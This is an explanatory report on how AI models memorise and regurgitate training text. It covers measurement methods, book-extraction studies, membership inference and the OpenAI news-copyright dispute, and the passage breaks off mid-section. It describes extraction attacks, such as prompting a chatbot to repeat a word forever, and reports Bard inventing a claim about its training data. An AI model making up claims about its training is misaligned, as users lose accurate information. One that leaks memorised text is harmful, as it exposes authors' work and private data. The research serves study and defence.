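# How reliably AI models report and avoid copying their training data

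## What memorisation is and what a model can know about its training data

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, computer code or images, and their developers train them on very large collections of existing examples. Most of their output is new, but with the right prompt, and occasionally with an ordinary one, a model will reproduce a newspaper article, a song lyric or a photograph almost exactly as it appeared in the training data. This matters to authors and publishers, and *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. It also matters for privacy and for working out whether a model solved a test question or had already seen the answer.

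People ask chatbots whether their book was in the training data, or whether a paragraph is copied from somewhere. They also ask chatbots to write in a particular style without reproducing anything. How far to trust the replies depends on what information the model has when it produces them, and explaining that takes some background on how models generate text.

### How a language model produces text

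A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a string of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", where "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible next words. Software picks one token, appends it to the string and runs the computation again. The software can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Or it can pick at random according to the probabilities (sampling), so the output may vary between attempts.

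The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt plus the tokens before it:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of one half, it will produce the passage about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will produce it about three times in five. So a model that reliably outputs a long passage word for word must be giving nearly every token a probability close to 1.

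The probabilities come from the model's weights, a huge set of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. For OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) whose training data is public, that text contained 4.6 trillion tokens and took up over 22 terabytes of disk space, according to *InfiniSearch* (2026). After pretraining alone, a model continues text but doesn't converse, so it may follow a question with more questions. It learns to converse in later chat training, first from example dialogues and then from judgements about which of two answers is better. The dialogues are a tiny fraction of the training text. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, estimates that OLMo 2's contain about 0.65 billion tokens.

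Image generators work differently, but they also consist of weights, which training adjusts to capture how pixels relate to each other and to captions.

### Memorisation, regurgitation and extraction

Courts, companies and researchers have used "memorisation" to mean different things, so Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) set out definitions in *The Files Are in the Computer*. A model has *memorised* a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. *Reconstruction* can use any method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. *Regurgitation* is narrower and means that the model outputs a near-exact copy, whether or not the user wanted one. *Extraction* is regurgitation that the user causes on purpose, often to measure memorisation.

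Memorisation is a lasting property of a model's weights, whether or not the model ever regurgitates the memorised text. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to the Google Books database, though they admit the analogy is imperfect. The database holds complete page images, including the one page in ten that Google permanently withholds from searchers, who see only snippets. OpenAI had claimed that its training taught its models to avoid memorisation, but when researchers told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began to output passages of training text that it had already memorised. A failed attempt at extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised a text.

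To count as a copy, an output must also reproduce a specific original. When researchers prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a copy: a grainy, slightly shifted version of one photograph from its training set. When a user had ChatGPT draw Darth Vader getting into a bicycle accident in Telford, the result was recognisably Darth Vader and may raise its own copyright questions, but it was not a copy because no such picture existed.

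A model's weights do not store articles as files, but the patterns in them can be detailed enough to identify a single text. OpenAI says its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data and only adjust their parameters to reflect patterns. Lemley and Cooper agree that weights hold statistical relationships rather than database entries. The economist Tyler Cowen once mocked talk of memorisation by pointing out that a toothpick, measured precisely enough, also contains today's *New York Times*. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer convincingly that the toothpick's "prompt" would have to spell out the whole article, whereas ChatGPT has continued *Times* articles with text that the prompt did not contain. That text can only have come from the weights. Whether the law should call this a copy is a separate question. In 2025 a Munich court ruled that it was one, in a case about ChatGPT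 and song lyrics, while an English court ruled the other way on Stable Diffusion.

### Four facts that are easy to run together

Suppose a chatbot outputs a paragraph that also appears in an old newspaper article. Saying that the chatbot copied it from its training data involves four separate claims: the article was in the training data, the model memorised it, the output matches it, and the match came from memory and not from something else.

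It may be impossible to reconstruct a training text from a model. A model can also memorise a passage and practically never output it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 gave some book passages probabilities too high for text it had never seen, but far too low for anyone to extract them by sampling. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, a researcher would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once.

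A model can also complete a passage word for word when that exact passage is not in its training data. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained a series of small models and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the model completed word for word from the first. They deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the training data and trained again from scratch. The retrained model still completed about 40% of them. When they deleted partial matches too, the figure fell to about 1%. Near-duplicates, shorter overlaps and predictable patterns such as counting accounted for the completions that remained after the deletions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment on a small version of OLMo 2 and reports that many of the memorised sequences were software licences and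 other boilerplate. Such text circulates in many slightly different versions, which may help explain why models can still complete it after every exact copy is deleted.

Cooper and colleagues object that a near-duplicate is training data for any practical purpose, and the drop from 40% to 1% supports their objection. The experiment still shows that the question "Was this in the training data?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how similar two texts must be to count as the same.

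The origin of a match is the easiest of the four facts to get wrong. A match can come from the prompt rather than the training data. ChatGPT will repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* when the prompt includes it, but it repeated a parody that Cooper and Grimmelmann had written equally well. Short matches can also mislead, because a good model can predict the next few words of a sentence that wasn't in its training data. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 reproduced 10-token snippets of Wikipedia written after its training cutoff about 24% as often as snippets from its training data. With 50-token snippets, matches to the later text almost disappeared.

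The cleanest way to define memory as a cause is counterfactual. Train many models on random subsets of the data, some containing a passage x and some not, and compare how well the two groups do on it. In words, the formula that *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) takes over from earlier work is:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

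A large difference means that the model's result on x is due to its exposure to x. Retraining a large model many times to test one passage would be far too expensive, so researchers usually compare the passage with similar text that the model cannot have seen.

### What a self-report can draw on

A model normally has no list of its training documents to consult, and its weights don't record which document changed what. If a developer has kept the data, separate software can search it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data in real time. The tool uses its own index, and only someone who holds the data can run it. A few systems have such a search built in. The one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) searches an index of its whole training corpus, some 11 billion chunks, as it answers,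 and returns the most similar chunks as likely sources.

An ordinary chatbot has nothing like this. It generates an answer about its training data token by token, as it does any other answer, and the content can come from only a few sources.

Public writing about AI is one source of a model's information about its training data. Pretraining data includes articles about language models, mostly earlier ones, since hardly anyone could describe a model before it existed. These articles are enough for a generic answer about web pages, books and code. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models' statements about their own behaviour are similarly generic. They asked models to predict, for example, how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when models were given the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated only weakly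 with what they did (0.24), and predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28). The study tested behaviour, not training data, but it would be odd if models could describe their pretraining more accurately than their own behaviour.

Chat training can directly supply a model's answers about itself. The *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) says that the model did not know who had created it, so its developers added training on that question. Murray, Qi and colleagues found in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) that Ai2's model Tülu 3 learned who made it from 220 prompts out of 940,000. It had learned a reply to a type of question, and sometimes credited Ai2 with other companies' models as well. Šekrst found that the stock phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a corpus close to OLMo 2's pretraining data, and roughly 2,400 to 2,900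 times per billion in the example dialogues used for chat training.

Šekrst's standard for what small models say about consciousness also applies to what models say about their training data. A statement is evidence for what it reports only if it is about the system producing it and depends on the state it reports. If a model has been trained to say "I was not trained on private messages", that statement fails the second condition even when it is true. It rests on the developer's word, which may be good evidence because the developer can check.

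A model can also get information from the system prompt, the developer's instructions placed before a conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its system prompts, and one of them describes events after Claude's training cutoff that the model can know "only from this notice". A search tool can show that a passage is on the web today, and the model may guess from this, perhaps wrongly, that the passage was in its training data. When none of these sources has the answer, a chatbot may well make one up. In 2023 Google's Bard produced the claim that its training data included Gmail, which Google denied (Willison, 2023).

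A model might still recognise training text by its familiarity. It assigns memorised text unusually high probabilities, which outside software can measure. Whether the model can use them when it answers questions about its training data is an empirical question. *Looking Inward* (2024) argues that some models have "privileged access" to certain facts about themselves, but Blandfort and Pawar found almost no sign of it in predictions of behaviour. Even a perfect sense of familiarity would track what the model had memorised rather than what its training set contained. A book it had trained on but not memorised would seem new, and a famous line would seem familiar even if the developer had excluded the book it came from.

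### Three kinds of claim

A model's output that it was or was not trained on something is a claim about the past. Checking that claim requires the training data or, if that is unavailable, a statistical test on the model.

The claim "this output is original" is about how one text relates to others. Anyone with a large enough collection of texts can check it by searching for matches, regardless of how the model produced the output. The result depends on the collection, since an output can be absent from the training data and still duplicate a poem published last week.

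A model's statement that "I will not reproduce this" is a prediction about its own output. Researchers can test it by prompting the model many times, including with prompts designed to make it copy, and counting the copies. Such statements often result from an instruction. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points to one that Anthropic now gives Claude.

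In a hypothetical example, a short story contains the sentence "The lamp on Harrow Skerry burns green for the drowned and white for the merely late." A user asks a chatbot for a paragraph about a lighthouse. The chatbot writes one and adds that it never trained on the story, that its paragraph is original, and that it will not reproduce the sentence about the lamp.

| What actually happened | "I was not trained on this story" | "This paragraph is original" | "I will not reproduce this sentence" |
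|---|---|---|---|
| The story was in the training data once and left no trace. The paragraph is new, and the sentence never comes out. | False | True | True |
| The story was in the training data hundreds of times. The paragraph contains the sentence, and so do later ones. | False | False | False |
| The story was not in the training data. The paragraph copies a different author's lighthouse story, and the Harrow Skerry sentence never comes out. | True | False | True |
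| The story was not in the training data, and the paragraph is new. A week later a user pastes in the sentence, asks for a spelling check, and gets it back unchanged. | True | True | False |

In the spelling check, the model breaks the promise by repeating words from the prompt, even though it memorised nothing. With the story that left no trace, the chatbot's denial is false, but prompting would not reveal this, and only someone with access to the training data could expose it.

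## How memorised text is measured

The most direct way to test whether a model has memorised a text is to give it the beginning and check whether it produces the rest. Researchers mostly do this with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because they can choose the decoding method and see the probability of every token. They need a copy of the text and, ideally, proof that it was in the training data.

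### Completing a known passage

The standard test is called *discoverable extraction*. A researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training document and splits them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The model receives the prefix and continues it for 50 tokens by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted only if the continuation matches the true suffix exactly, including punctuation. The extraction rate is the fraction of passages extracted from a random set, and AI companies often give this figure in the reports they publish with new models.

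The 50-token minimum, somewhat under 40 English words, is a convention. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 tokens as the shortest output that the field tends to accept as valid evidence.

A chat model may respond to the prefix with a comment or a question instead of continuing it, so researchers usually test the base version, which has only been pretrained. The test measures what text the weights have memorised, and a chatbot built on the same weights may output much less of it.

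### From one attempt to many

Chatbots normally sample their tokens, so a single greedy output is a poor guide to how often users would see a copy. *Probabilistic extraction* measures that frequency. Call q the probability that one sample reproduces the suffix exactly, which is the product of its 50 token probabilities. One sample misses with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Therefore:

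P(at least one exact copy in n samples) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a model gives each of the 50 tokens in the suffix a probability of 0.9. Then q = 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about one copy in 194 attempts. With 100 samples, the chance of at least one copy is about 40%, and it takes about 580 samples to reach 95%. Greedy decoding would instead produce the suffix every time, because a token with probability 0.9 is always the top choice.

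Greedy decoding can also miss a passage that sampling often produces. In one example from *The Great Gatsby*, the greedy output of Meta's Llama 1 13B (13 billion parameters) matched the book except that it ended with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, which counts as a failure under the standard test. But the exact suffix had a probability of 0.143, so sampling would produce it about one time in seven.

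Researchers can calculate q exactly in one pass through the model, without drawing hundreds of samples. They feed the model the prefix and the true suffix together, then multiply the probabilities it gives to each token of the suffix.

Researchers have to decide how large q, the probability that a model produces a passage in a single sample, must be for the passage to count as extracted. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use a threshold of 0.1%. At that level, a researcher would need about 3,000 samples to be 95% sure of seeing a copy. Even so, a 50-token suffix reaches the threshold only if its tokens have an average probability of about 87%, far higher than in ordinary prose.

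### Copies with small differences

An exact-match test misses copies that any reader would recognise. In another *Gatsby* passage, Llama 2 70B tended to add a space, writing "money— that" where the source text had "money—that". The exact suffix had less than a 0.1% chance of appearing, so even the probabilistic test recorded no extraction. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) allowed small differences and found at least a 78% chance that the model would reproduce the passage.

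To detect near-verbatim copies, researchers measure the *edit distance* (also called Levenshtein distance) between two texts, which is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If each word were one token, turning "the grey cat sat" into "the gray cat sat down" would take two edits, replacing "grey" with "gray" and adding "down". Researchers set a limit, such as five edits in 50 tokens, and count any output within it as a near-verbatim match.

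Near-verbatim copying is easy to check with greedy decoding, since there is only one output to compare. The probabilistic version has to add up the probabilities of every acceptable variant, and there are too many to list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, substituting at most two tokens in a 50-token passage already gives more than a trillion variants. Sampling avoids the list, but a reliable estimate for a passage near the 0.1% threshold takes about 100,000 samples.

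Cooper and colleagues use a form of *beam search* instead, which follows several likely continuations at once:

1. Start from the prefix and keep up to 20 partial continuations at a time.
2. Extend each of them with its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates.
3. Keep the 20 most probable candidates, discard the rest, and repeat for each token of the suffix.
4. At the last token, keep all 800, pick out those within five edits of the true suffix, and add up their probabilities.

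The sum is a lower bound, because the search may have discarded some acceptable variants. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. The shortcut works because a memorised continuation consists mostly of the model's top choices. Any token other than the top choice has a probability of at most one half. A continuation with ten such tokens therefore has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, just under the 0.1% threshold, so a 50-token continuation that meets the threshold can contain at most nine. For the *Gatsby* passage that ended in an ellipsis, the search raised the measured probability of a copy from 0.143 to at least 0.716.

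The choice of test changes the result a good deal. These are the extraction rates that Cooper and colleagues report for the largest OLMo 2 model, using passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data:

| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The same model on the same passages has an extraction rate of 0.61% or 2.57%, depending on the method. The gap between methods grows with model size. For *Gatsby*, near-verbatim matching added 76 passages to the count for the smallest Llama 2 model and 1,606 for the largest, where they made up more than a third of extractable passages. Many of the differences in these added passages were in spelling and punctuation, possibly because the models had trained on several editions of the book. Comparing models on exact matches alone therefore tends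 to understate how much more the larger one has memorised.

### Separating memory from good guessing

To rule out good guessing, researchers run the same test on text that the model cannot have memorised. For the book study, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on novels published in 2025, after the models' training cutoff. In one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no 50-token suffix outside the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability of even 10⁻¹⁵, a trillion times below their threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It could complete only four short stretches, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, both quoted in the book and common on the web.

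These checks suggest that 0.1% is a very cautious threshold. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with one that comes from the comparison itself. They collect N control passages that resemble the passage under test but postdate the training cutoff, and score them all by the same method. Then they compute:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the passage) ÷ (N + 1)

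If none of 4,999 controls scores as high as the passage, p is 1 in 5,000. The researcher chooses an acceptable false-positive rate in advance, such as 1 in 1,000, and claims memorisation only when p is at or below that rate. The reliability of this test depends on how closely the controls match the passage. If the controls are more obscure or harder to predict, a passage the model merely guessed would look memorised.

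The correction matters most for short suffixes, which a model can often guess. On Wikipedia, the largest OLMo 2 model completed 7.54% of 10-token suffixes from its training data but only 0.74% of 50-token ones. After the researchers set the thresholds to allow a false-positive rate of about 0.1% and subtracted that rate, the 50-token result was higher, at 2.64% compared with 1.06% for 10-token suffixes.

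### Two hundred books

The largest application of these methods to books is the 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues. They took 200 titles from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used in training its Llama models. They chose 100 at random and the rest by hand, including popular books, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on 14 open-weight models.

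For each book, they tested the first 100 tokens, moved 10 characters forward, tested the next 100, and so on to the end. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 overlapping tests. The overlap is deliberate, since outsiders rarely know how a developer cut a book into pieces for training, and a passage may come out from one starting point and not from another. The study then reports *coverage*, the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose probability reaches a chosen level:

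| Model | Book | q at least 1% | q at least 10% | q at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
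| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Pythia 12B, a smaller model from a research group, were both trained on Books3, which contains the novels *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*. Llama had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* but almost none of *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta. Pythia had memorised hardly any of either novel.

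Most of the 200 books had low coverage, as *Sandman Slim* did. In the two models whose full distributions the study plots, Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2% for most books even at the lowest threshold. Larger models usually memorised more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models more than older ones of about the same size. Developers' choices also affected memorisation. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, but about 6% for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 2.5 and 4% for a DeepSeek model.

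The measured amount of memorised text also depends on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with the usual 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For other books, coverage levelled off well short of the whole text as prefixes got longer. A coverage figure therefore applies only to the test that produced it, and a low figure from short prompts may miss a good deal of memorised text.

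Average rates hide this variation. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, and AI companies facing lawsuits have used such low averages to call memorisation a rare bug. But a model would score 0.6% if it had memorised six books in every thousand completely and nothing else, or if it had memorised about two pages of every 300-page book. Llama 3.1 70B is closer to the first case, since it had memorised effectively all of Orwell's *1984*. Copyright infringement generally depends on whether someone copied a particular work, which an average doesn't show. The 200 books also don't give a reliable average for Books3, because the researchers chose half of them by hand, partly for their popularity.

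Popularity seems to explain much of why models memorise some texts more than others. Ma, Domingo and colleagues found in *Memorization* that the share of a book they could extract from Llama 3 models rose with the book's popularity, and probably with the number of copies in the training data. This fits Cooper and colleagues' finding that several companies' models had memorised the same passages, such as famous lines from *Beloved* that many websites quote.

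A model with high coverage may still be unable to recite a book, because the test supplies a fresh piece of the real text before every suffix. Copying a novel this way would require already having half of it. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tested whether a model could generate *Harry Potter* as one continuous text. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the novel and, along the way, the chapter headings. It generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, also recovered near-verbatim book text from deployed chat models.

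### How likely a copy has to be

Probabilities raise a legal question that a yes-or-no test leaves out. If a model would produce a page of a novel once in a thousand attempts, does the model contain a copy of that page? Lemley and Cooper point out that copyright law has never had to decide whether stored information that may or may not produce a copy is itself a copy. They expect courts to take a functional approach and to find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find that result unsatisfying as policy but think it the likeliest under current law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss.)

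That approach might miss a great deal of memorised text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. For *The Hunger Games*, they used its 2025 prequel, after removing the lines it quotes from Poe's "The Raven", which the model would know from elsewhere. The highest-scoring passage in each newer book set the threshold for counting passages in the older one as memorised.

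By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But with 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word with 95% certainty, or at least 18.7% if the test allows five edits. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison with controls and can also be extracted within a realistic number of attempts. Their limit of 100,000 is illustrative, and a court that asked for *straightforward* extraction might well set a much lower one.

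### Matching ordinary output against a corpus

All the tests described so far begin with a passage the researcher suspects the model has memorised. When a chatbot writes an essay or a product description, nobody knows in advance what it might have copied. Researchers can instead search a large reference corpus for wording from the finished text, as Aerni and colleagues did with answers to ordinary prompts.

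The usual result is an *overlap rate*, the share of the output that lies inside long strings found word for word in the corpus:

overlap rate = words inside matching strings of at least L words ÷ all words in the output

Some researchers count characters or tokens instead of words. Whatever the unit, the result depends heavily on L, the minimum length for a match to count. Suppose a 200-word answer contains a 40-word sentence from an encyclopaedia and, elsewhere, an 8-word stock phrase. If L is 5, both strings count and the overlap rate is 24%. If L is 20, only the sentence counts and the rate is 20%. If L is 50, the rate is zero, even though a fifth of the answer is copied.

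L has no agreed value. Developers face a similar matching problem when they check whether test questions have leaked into their training data, and they use quite short strings. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta looked for runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. Eight tokens are about six words, and many six-word phrases occur in thousands of unrelated documents.

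A longer minimum match length excludes most stock phrases, but not Bible verses, legal boilerplate or famous quotations. Ignoring every string that appears in many documents would exclude those too, but it would also exclude the most popular books and songs, which models are most likely to have memorised.

The developers of most commercial chatbots keep their training data private, so outside researchers search a large collection of web pages instead. If a chatbot copies from a licensed archive or a book that isn't in the collection, the search finds nothing and the output looks original. If the search does find a match, the model may never have trained on that page. Tracing tools such as OLMoTrace avoid this problem by searching the training data itself, but this is possible only for the few models whose data is open. Even then, the model may have learned the words from a different document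 than the one the tool finds.

Searching the full training data can still miss a copied passage, because its source may not contain it word for word. Developers and researchers often define membership in a dataset by *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive tokens. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues examined, a text belongs to a dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any document in it. The choice of n strongly affects the results. In their retraining experiment, the models could still complete about 40% of the deleted sequences when n was 50 (exact copies only), but about 1% when n was 5 (any five consecutive tokens in common).

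The researchers then tried to exploit the definition. They picked texts too new for the models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one variant, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones so that the training data would not share long runs with the original text. After a short round of extra training on the damaged versions, even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, completed the original word for word. Cutting the text into short chunks worked much less well.

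A dishonest developer could use this trick to train a model on test questions and still report no overlap. But the experiment is weak evidence that models can reproduce text they never saw, because the researchers made every damaged version from the original, and together the versions contained all of it. Cooper and colleagues' objection that near-duplicates are training data for practical purposes applies even more strongly here. The experiment does show that a search for exact strings can find nothing even when the training data effectively contained the text.

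### 24 copies in 20 million chats

The largest published count of copying in real conversations comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by the *New York Times* and other news publishers. The court ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, OpenAI says its expert searched the sample for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation (0.00012%, or about one per 830,000 conversations). OpenAI repeated the figure in a brief of 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

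This evidence comes from one side of a case that the court has not decided, but by OpenAI's account, the publishers' own experts found rates that were no higher, between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The longest copies anyone identified were 29 and 43 words long. Since experts on both sides searched the same conversations and found almost nothing, it is reasonable to accept that word-for-word copies of these articles are very rare in this sample.

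The figure is a share of all conversations, including those about recipes, homework and computer code, in which nobody would expect a news article to appear, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT copies an article when asked for one. OpenAI argues that people don't use ChatGPT to reproduce old articles. If, hypothetically, one chat in 10,000 asked for the text of an article, the sample would contain 2,000 such chats, and 24 copies would be 1.2% of them. The number of copies also grows with use, and at OpenAI's rate a billion conversations would contain about 1,200.

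The numerator is also incomplete. The expert searched only for the works at issue in the lawsuit, about 10.8 million articles according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. A chat that reproduced a song lyric, a page of a novel or an article from any other newspaper would not count. OpenAI counts "verbatim" instances but, where it gives the figure, does not state a minimum length or any allowance for small edits. Under a strict rule, a changed dash or a skipped word could have kept a copy out of the total. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the 20 million conversations (200 to 1,200) might support their claim of verbatim copying.

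The two sides also disagree about the sample. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the logs they had asked for, and redacted the rest so heavily that they became "unusable". They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. If they are right about the redactions, the search could have missed copies, because a string with a word blacked out no longer matches.

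Chat logs also don't measure what the model has memorised. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for such text and has added a filter that blocks regurgitation. In March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before that filter, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. A low rate of regurgitation in conversations with these safeguards describes the whole product, and the model's weights may hold much more memorised text.

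Both sides' experts also tried to make the models copy articles. OpenAI says that its expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in over 68,000 outputs. With more than 9,400 prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles, ChatGPT reproduced on average 2.3% of their content. Experts for three groups of publishers used over 250 million prompts, some of them on models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users can't reach. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each article they obtained parts of. OpenAI presents these percentages as small, which they are for any single article, but 2.6% of the roughly six million articles that the *Times* alone is suing over would be 156,000 articles.

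## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Extraction only finds text that a model can reproduce. Pythia was trained on both *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* but can reproduce almost nothing of either, so a novelist who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book needs a more sensitive test. *Membership inference* tries to provide one. Training on a document usually causes a slight increase in the probability a model assigns to it, and the test looks for that increase in the finished model. Researchers call a text from the training data a *member* and any other text a *non-member*.

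### How a membership test works

1. Run the text through the model and compute the *loss*, which is the average surprise per token: loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n. Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. If every token had a probability of one half, the loss would be 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At 0.9 it would be 0.11.
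2. Adjust the loss for how predictable the text is.
3. Choose a threshold, and call every text that scores beyond it a member.
4. Repeat this for many texts whose status is known, and report how well the scores separate members from non-members.

Loss needs adjusting for how predictable the text is, because a software licence has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a poem in dialect may have a high loss even if the model did. One correction divides the loss by the size of the text after file compression, since repetitive text compresses well. Another, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, on the theory that unseen text contains more very unlikely words. The most direct correction subtracts the loss of a *reference model*, a similar model that did not train on the text. Suppose the licence has a loss of 1.2 under both models, and the poem has a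 loss of 3.0 under the model being tested and 3.3 under the reference. The 0.3 difference suggests that the tested model trained on the poem, even though the licence has the lower loss.

Researchers usually summarise the result as an *AUC*, the chance that a random member (a text in the training data) scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0. AUC is a poor measure of how often a test wrongly flags non-members, so careful researchers also set the threshold to flag only 1% of non-members and report the share of members flagged.

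### Old texts against new ones

To evaluate a membership test, researchers need to know which of the texts they test it on were in the model's training data. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues checked ten leading models and found that none had disclosed its training data (*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, 2024). Many researchers have therefore used publication dates. They assume that a model trained on old Wikipedia articles, and they know that it can't have trained on articles written after its release.

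But old and new articles also differ in topic, vocabulary and style. An article about a 2024 election contains names and events that an older model predicts poorly, and a test can pick up on this without detecting whether the article was in the training data. Das and colleagues showed in 2024 how serious this problem is. They built simple classifiers that never used the model, and these beat the published membership tests on several standard benchmarks, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026).

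In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) used the loss of Meta's LLaMA 65B to distinguish Wikipedia articles from before 2017 (members) from articles from after March 2024 (non-members), with an AUC of 0.74. The AUC fell to 0.57 when they compared old and new versions of the same articles. The second comparison may be too hard a test, because a revised article often keeps sentences from the old version, so the "non-members" contain some training text. But Fu and colleagues also found results close to guessing when they tested three common assumptions on data that developers had used for pretraining.

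### Counting the copies

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) used OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose training data is public, so membership did not have to be guessed. A search index gave the exact number of times each sentence occurred in the data. The sentences were 10 to 16 words long and came from the middles of six classic novels. Nik Khah made most non-members by replacing one word of a real sentence with a near-synonym, then confirmed that the edited version appeared nowhere in OLMo 2's main training corpus.

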